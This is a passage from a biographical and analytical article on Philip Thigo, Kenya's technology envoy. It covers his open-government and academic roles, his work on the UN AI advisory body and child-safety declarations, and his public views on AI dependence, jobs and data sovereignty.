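GBSN also says that Thigo advised the agriculture minister and was "key in developing" Kenya's agricultural growth strategy and its food security plan. The food security plan was part of the Big Four, President Uhuru Kenyatta's second-term priorities. Thigo's 2018 slides detail one proposal, in which small businesses in about 40 farming areas would give 1 million to 1.5 million farmers better access to markets. The slides confirm that he knew the plan well enough to present it to an international audience, but they do not show which parts he wrote.

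GBSN also lists him as a senior consultant to the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) Africa bureau, but gives no dates or projects.

In August 2018 Apolitical named Thigo one of the world's 100 most influential people in digital government. It chose its first such list from more than 500 nominations by 130 experts in governments, international organisations, universities and business. The list also included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and another Kenyan, Linet Kwamboka, who had helped coordinate the country's open data programme. The listing is good evidence that people in the field knew Thigo, but it is little evidence of whether the Data Cube worked, because that project had launched only three months earlier.

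### The 2022 interview

In a 2022 interview for the Open Government Partnership (OGP) series *Faces of Open Government*, Thigo was asked whether Kenya might join countries such as France and Britain in making OGP commitments on digital governance. He responded by asking both how to govern with digital technologies and "how can we govern the technologies themselves" so that they do not make society more unequal.

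He answered the first question by saying that governments should hear from citizens in close to real time, and might sometimes use predictive analytics, software that forecasts needs from past data. He said they should also set up a legal mechanism for public participation with measurable results. This was a more ambitious version of Huduma, SODNET's complaints service, because the government would run the system and be legally required to listen.

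He had less to say on the second question. He mentioned that Kenya had commissioned a task force on emerging technologies, but proposed no rule or regulator. He pointed to four commitments in the fourth plan as a basis for digital governance: open data, public participation, public services and access to information. He admitted that none of them was explicitly about it. Only the commitment on access to information was later substantially completed.

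Thigo nevertheless called the OGP perhaps the "best tested, trusted, and agile mechanism to future-proof democracy". That was generous, given how little of its plans the Kenyan government had finished. His more modest argument, that trust comes from gradual reforms that officials and citizens work on together, fits the reviews better. They found that commitments did best when an agency and an NGO both cared about the result.

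### Thunderbird in Nairobi

Thunderbird opened its Nairobi centre, its first in sub-Saharan Africa, in 2019. The centre recruits students, keeps in touch with alumni and supports the school's degree courses and executive education. It now operates as a "virtual regional center", according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Sub-Saharan Africa*.

Thigo may have known Sanjeev Khagram, Thunderbird's future dean, through the data partnership. Khagram attended the 2015 forum in Nairobi on behalf of the global network, according to PASGR. It is not known whether this led to Thigo's job at the school.

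Thigo's title at Thunderbird varies by source:

- **Director for Africa** in an undated article by Talk Africa, probably from late 2020 or 2021, because Kenya's three-year term on the OGP's board was just beginning
- **Senior Director for Africa** in GBSN's undated biography
- **Executive Director for Africa** in The Star in August 2024, and in CIO Africa's *Amb. Philip Thigo Named In Apolitical’s 2025 Global AI Governance Leaders*
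- **Founding director for Africa** in ECOSOC's biography of May 2025, which puts the job in the past

Most likely, he was the first person in the post and his title later rose to executive director. "Founding" would then describe his place in the centre's history rather than a separate job. He was at Thunderbird by September 2022, since Talk Africa still called Ruto the Deputy President, and may have been there since the centre opened in 2019. He probably left between August 2024 and May 2025. CIO Africa used the present tense in 2025, but may have been drawing on an old biography.

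The centre's best-documented event is the regional launch of the 100 Million Learners initiative in 2022, a few months after the main launch in Phoenix. With a $25 million donation from Francis and Dionne Najafi, Thunderbird planned to offer five free online courses in management and entrepreneurship, eventually in 40 languages including Swahili. It hoped to reach 100 million people by 2030, and Kenya was one of ten countries chosen for the first year. Africa.com's *ASU Thunderbird School Of Global Management Brings 100 Million Learners Global Initiative* (2022) lists the head of Kenya's Konza technology city, a cabinet minister who spoke for President Kenyatta, and Khagram as leading guests, but does not mention Thigo.

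As head of the school's Africa work, and with contacts in government, Thigo may well have helped to arrange the event. But it is harder to document what he did at Thunderbird than that he worked there. Monica Kerretts-Makau was academic director of the Nairobi centre, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Monica Kerretts-Makau*, so Thigo probably worked more on partnerships and representing the school than on teaching.

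### Several posts at once

Thigo worked for Thunderbird and the Kenyan government at the same time for at least two years, and probably for more than three. GBSN lists four roles as current: Thunderbird director, adviser at the Presidency, UNDP consultant and OGP point of contact. He also remained Kenya's focal point for the data partnership. In October 2023 he joined the UN's advisory body on AI.

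When Talk Africa quoted Thigo on how the OGP could survive elections, it identified him by his Thunderbird job. A reader would not have known that he was also the official coordinating the OGP for Kenya, and so was speaking about his own work.

A government with no budget for open government commitments benefits when a university also employs its adviser, and Thigo's contacts in one job could help in another. Holding several posts at once also raises ordinary questions about conflicts of interest, particularly when a school and a government support the same programme, as they did at the 2022 launch. GBSN's biography lists the posts but does not explain how he divided his time, who paid him for what, or whether he stepped back from decisions that affected another employer.

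The Government of Kenya's draft of the fourth plan names INFONET Africa, an NGO Thigo co-founded, among the civil society partners for Commitment 4. Thigo was coordinating the plan for the government at the time. GBSN lists his Infonet post as a past one, so he may have had no remaining tie to the NGO. But the OGP relies on NGOs to challenge officials as well as work with them, which is harder when the official helped found the NGO.

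## Special Envoy on Technology and his public positions on AI

### The appointment

Thigo became Kenya's first Special Envoy on Technology, most likely in 2024, after joining the UN's advisory body on AI. The Star and Nairobi News did not call him an envoy when they covered his UN selection in October 2023. CIO Africa's undated article about the appointment, *Of Kenya’s First Special Envoy On Technology*, already mentions his UN role. He was in the post by March 2025, when Mwanaspoti photographed him for an interview.

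A second undated article, CIO Africa's *What Does Thigo's Appointment Portend For Kenya?*, calls him the former executive director of Thunderbird. In August 2024, The Star still gave that as his current job. If both are right, he was appointed after that August, but The Star may have used an old biography. The CIO Africa article is not a careful source either, as it calls the business school the "Thunderbird School of Government".

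Thigo told Mwanaspoti that he was "the first tech ambassador in Africa". The CIO Africa articles support only the claim that he was Kenya's first. Denmark created the best-known post of this kind in 2017, reasoning that large technology companies had become so important to small countries that Denmark should deal with them much as it deals with foreign governments.

AfricaCom, a telecoms conference, listed Thigo among Africa's 100 most influential technology leaders in 2023, according to ECOSOC. He received a state honour, Moran of the Order of the Burning Spear, on 12 December that year. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gave him one of its RISE25 awards in August 2024. These honours show that he was well regarded, but not what his work achieved.

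### What the envoy does

CIO Africa lists the envoy's duties as advising the presidency, supporting the technology industry, and bringing together the people and organisations involved in Kenya's digital plans. Its other article adds a foreign role: representing Kenya in international talks on technology policy and seeking partners and investment. Because the post is in the President's office, Thigo presumably answers to William Ruto.

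A cabinet secretary runs the ICT ministry, which has its own budget and agencies, including the ICT Authority, and can issue policies and pay for networks. An envoy has to persuade others to do these things, which is roughly the position Thigo had been in as the government's coordinator for the Open Government Partnership. He told Mwanaspoti that he spends almost 70% of his time out of the office meeting people. This makes his work hard to assess from outside, because a successful meeting usually leads to someone else's agreement or programme.

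Both CIO Africa articles are promotional, and one describes his leadership as a "beacon of hope". Neither quotes a critic, states the post's budget or cites a law or official notice that created it. If the post rests only on a presidential decision, a later president could end it just as easily.

### The UN advisory body and its report

The UN Secretary-General set up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which several of Thigo's biographies call a "Board", in October 2023. Thigo was one of its 39 members, who came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Members served in a personal capacity, so he did not represent Kenya, although CIO Africa presented his seat as a way to shape global policy in line with Kenya's interests.

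The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It argued that a few countries and companies were making most of the decisions about AI and that many countries had no part in any of the main international initiatives. Its non-binding recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity and a small AI office within the UN.

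The UN has since put two of these proposals into practice in some form, creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The body's report therefore had more effect than most reports by advisory groups. It lists Thigo as a member but does not attribute proposals to individuals, so it does not show which ideas, if any, came from him. The fund and the emphasis on capacity are close to what he has argued for in public, but they were also standard demands from developing countries.

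### The 2024 resolution and Kenya's AI strategy

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages governments to develop rules for safe and trustworthy AI, protect human rights when they use it, and help poorer countries get access to it. It is not legally binding.

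Such a text is hard to credit to any one person. Resolutions record states' positions without naming the officials who negotiated them, so even clear evidence of Kenyan support would not show what Thigo did. It is also unclear whether he was already envoy that March. He could have contributed as a presidential adviser, but showing this would take negotiating records or an account from another delegation.

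Kenya published its first national AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030, in March 2025. Its priorities are computing infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, and it also covers skills, investment, ethics and governance. It was a much fuller answer to the question Thigo had raised in 2022 about how to govern technologies themselves. The strategy still needs laws and money before it changes much.

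The ICT ministry published the strategy and is its official owner. The UN agency WIPO credits Thigo with shaping "national and regional strategies", and he told the agency that his current work included "shaping sovereign AI strategies". Neither phrase refers to a specific chapter or policy, or to this strategy in particular. As an envoy who advises the President on technology, he was very probably consulted, but that does not show that he wrote it.

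The biography that ECOSOC published in May 2025 includes his listings and awards but mentions neither the resolution nor the strategy, although both were finished by then. The omission is weak evidence that he did not play a leading part in either text, since the biography would have been an obvious place to mention it.

### The AI Hub and the child safety declaration

Thigo has also served on the steering group of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy set up with the UN Development Programme after holding the G7 presidency in 2024. The Hub aims to help African companies find computing power, data, training and investors. His seat gives him some say over its direction.

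Thigo's most recent diplomatic project concerns children. On 17 September 2026, he announced that Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration about AI safety, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). He said the subject had gained momentum after President Ruto and French President Emmanuel Macron held a session on it at a summit in Nairobi. Their talks covered children's safety. Capital FM named Australia and the United Kingdom as participants, citing "the Ministry" without specifying which one, and gave no title, draft or signing date for the declaration.

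Kenya had already joined related efforts. *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age*, a UN News report republished by Global Issues (2026), lists it among the first 17 countries in a coalition launched at the Geneva dialogue on 7 July. The coalition's founding declaration describes children as users who need protection and who also have a right to influence how companies build AI. Its members promised to include children's views in the design and oversight of AI systems. Kenya also joined G7 leaders that year in a statement on minors' safety online, as Tongola reported in *G7, Kenya, and partners call for safer digital spaces for minors*.

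It is unclear what became of the declaration Thigo described, partly because governments issued several similar texts that autumn. The first appeared four days after his announcement, when the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The call concerned the most capable AI systems rather than children.

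The next was the Paris Declaration of 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. They promised to develop common methods for testing advanced models, share warnings about serious incidents and give whistleblowers a safe way to raise concerns. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. The UK also signed, but Kenya and Australia did not. The text does not mention children, so this is unlikely to be the declaration Thigo meant. Kenya's absence fits poorly with its government's stated aim of being at the centre of the global conversation on AI.

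A better match is the charter on safer AI for children that Macron's office published a day later, on 10 November, in the name of the coalition Kenya had joined in July. The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) sets out common principles and a joint commitment to independent research, with annexes on how to organise the research and report its results. The same day, The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported on a French-led declaration, presumably the same initiative, and on a call at the Paris Peace Forum never to expose children to untested AI models.

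The French connection and the subject both match what Thigo had said. The countries match less well, since neither Australia nor the UK was among the coalition's first 17 members. Kenya, Australia and the UK all belong to an international network of government bodies that test advanced AI, so they may have been preparing something separate. Kenya probably supports the charter, since it belongs to the coalition, but joining in July did not commit it to a text published in November.

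According to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026), Kenya and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a joint declaration in September 2026 on responsible AI, research and practical uses. This was a partnership between a government and a company, whereas Thigo had described an agreement among countries. He was still envoy when he made his announcement on 17 September.

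### Dependence, children and exclusion

Thigo gave the fullest recent account of his views in a radio interview on 17 August 2026. He named three risks for Kenya: loss of human agency, the safety of children, and exclusion.

His concern about loss of agency was that people would let AI think for them. "We are delegating our thinking to machines", he said in Capital FM's *Government Warns Against ‘Outsourcing Our Brains’ to AI* (2026), calling this the number one risk. He wanted Kenyans to ask what they were using AI for instead of taking pride in how many of them used it.

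In a survey by the research company GWI, 97.5% of Kenyan respondents aged 16 and over had used an AI tool in the previous month, the highest share of any country covered. According to Capital FM's *‘Jobs will be lost’* (2026), Thigo pointed out that this did not mean Kenya had the most AI users in absolute terms. A more serious limitation is that GWI surveys people who are already online, so it leaves out many of the Kenyans most at risk of the exclusion he was worried about.

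Thigo said that parents were "allowing technology to parent our kids" and needed to understand it well enough to guide their children. The government was preparing a national conversation about safe use and did not want to start with bans. This approach leaves much of the work of protecting children to families. The international coalition assigns more of it to the companies and governments that design and oversee AI, and the two approaches can conflict. Parents can limit the hours a child spends with a chatbot, but they have no practical way to test how it will respond to a child in distress. Thigo did not explain in the interview what Kenya should require of companies.

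His third concern was that AI might exclude most people from opportunity "not because of choice, but because of speed". People who could not learn new skills or get new tools in time would fall behind. One of his remedies was shared computing. A business serving smallholder farmers earns little from each customer and may never be able to afford its own powerful computers, but it could pay for part of a system that several industries use. Thigo did not say who would build such a system or decide who could use it.

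### Jobs

In the same interview, Thigo said that "the reality is jobs will be lost", and he thought it wrong to sugarcoat this. He advised people to start using AI in their current work, because "anybody today who does not have your job plus AI will be displaced".

Capital FM reported him as saying that 170 million jobs could be created and 92 million lost by 2030 as AI transformed workplaces, a net gain of 78 million. These numbers come from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* and cover much more than AI. The Forum asked large employers about several changes, including new technology, ageing populations, the shift to cleaner energy, slower growth and trade tensions. It separately estimated that AI and information processing would create about 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million, a net gain of around 2 million, compared with the 78 million in the station's headline.

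The reporter may have introduced the confusion, since the sentence linking all the figures to AI is a paraphrase. Capital FM's longer article on the interview correctly attributes the figures to technological and other structural changes. Thigo asked listeners whether they would be "in the net loss, or the net gain", so he evidently had the forecast in mind.

Even when quoted correctly, the forecast is a poor guide for a worker in Nairobi. It is global, so the new jobs may appear in other countries, and it relies on what large employers expected before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. Most Kenyans work informally, for themselves or for very small businesses that such a survey does not cover.

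Thigo wants people to start using AI immediately, but he also warns them not to let it think for them. His comments on education suggest how he would reconcile the two. He said students should still learn medicine, law or teaching, and learn to use AI on top of that knowledge. Someone trained this way could notice when an AI system was wrong. But a student who uses AI for every exercise may never acquire that knowledge, and Thigo did not address how schools should prevent this.

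He had been more reassuring in 2025, when a writer at Mwanaspoti asked whether AI would take his job. Thigo said it would not, because AI has to generate its output from things people have already made and "will never have independent thought or original thought". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported that month. Thigo's practical advice hardly changed between the two interviews. In 2025 he suggested that the writer use AI to study two decades of his own articles, and in 2026 he recommended it to journalists for research and scripts. But by 2026 he no longer promised that people who did creative work were safe.

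### Importing "finished intelligence"

Thigo applies the same idea of outsourcing to whole countries. In an interview with WIPO after he became WIPO GREEN's ambassador for Kenya, he compared data to the raw materials that many developing countries have long exported while importing finished goods. With AI, he said, they might export data and import "finished intelligence".

The comparison works well for money and skills. If foreign companies train their models partly on Kenyan data and then sell access to Kenyan businesses, most of the profit and expertise stays abroad. It works less well in that data, unlike copper, can be copied, so a country that sells it can still use it at home. Holding on to data would therefore achieve little unless Kenya also had the researchers, computers and companies to use it.

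Thigo seems to accept this. He told WIPO that sovereignty did not mean isolation and that a country could keep its independence while taking part in global innovation. On the radio, he called for more spending on research, better access to markets and more government buying from local firms. He also described Kenya's reliance on foreign investors as a risk. He cited two Kenyan companies, the small-business lender Pezesha and the food distributor Twiga Foods, as examples of good ideas that can run into trouble when the rest of the economy is not ready for them.

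It is hard to decide which kinds of dependence on foreign companies are acceptable, and Thigo has not set out a test for telling a good partnership from a bad one. The agreement with Anthropic could help Kenyans build useful services, but it could also tie them more closely to a foreign supplier. Shared computing would make AI cheaper for farmers, but it would not make Kenya more independent if a foreign company owned the machines.

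His plans for WIPO GREEN raise a similar question about patents. He calls intellectual property "trust infrastructure". An inventor who knows that a licence will protect a new irrigation pump, for example, has less reason to keep it out of Kenya, and clear ownership may also reassure investors. But a patent can also make the pump too expensive for the farmers who need it, an objection he did not address in the interview. His goals for the term, which had just begun, also included more local manufacturing, more training and more licensing between developing countries.
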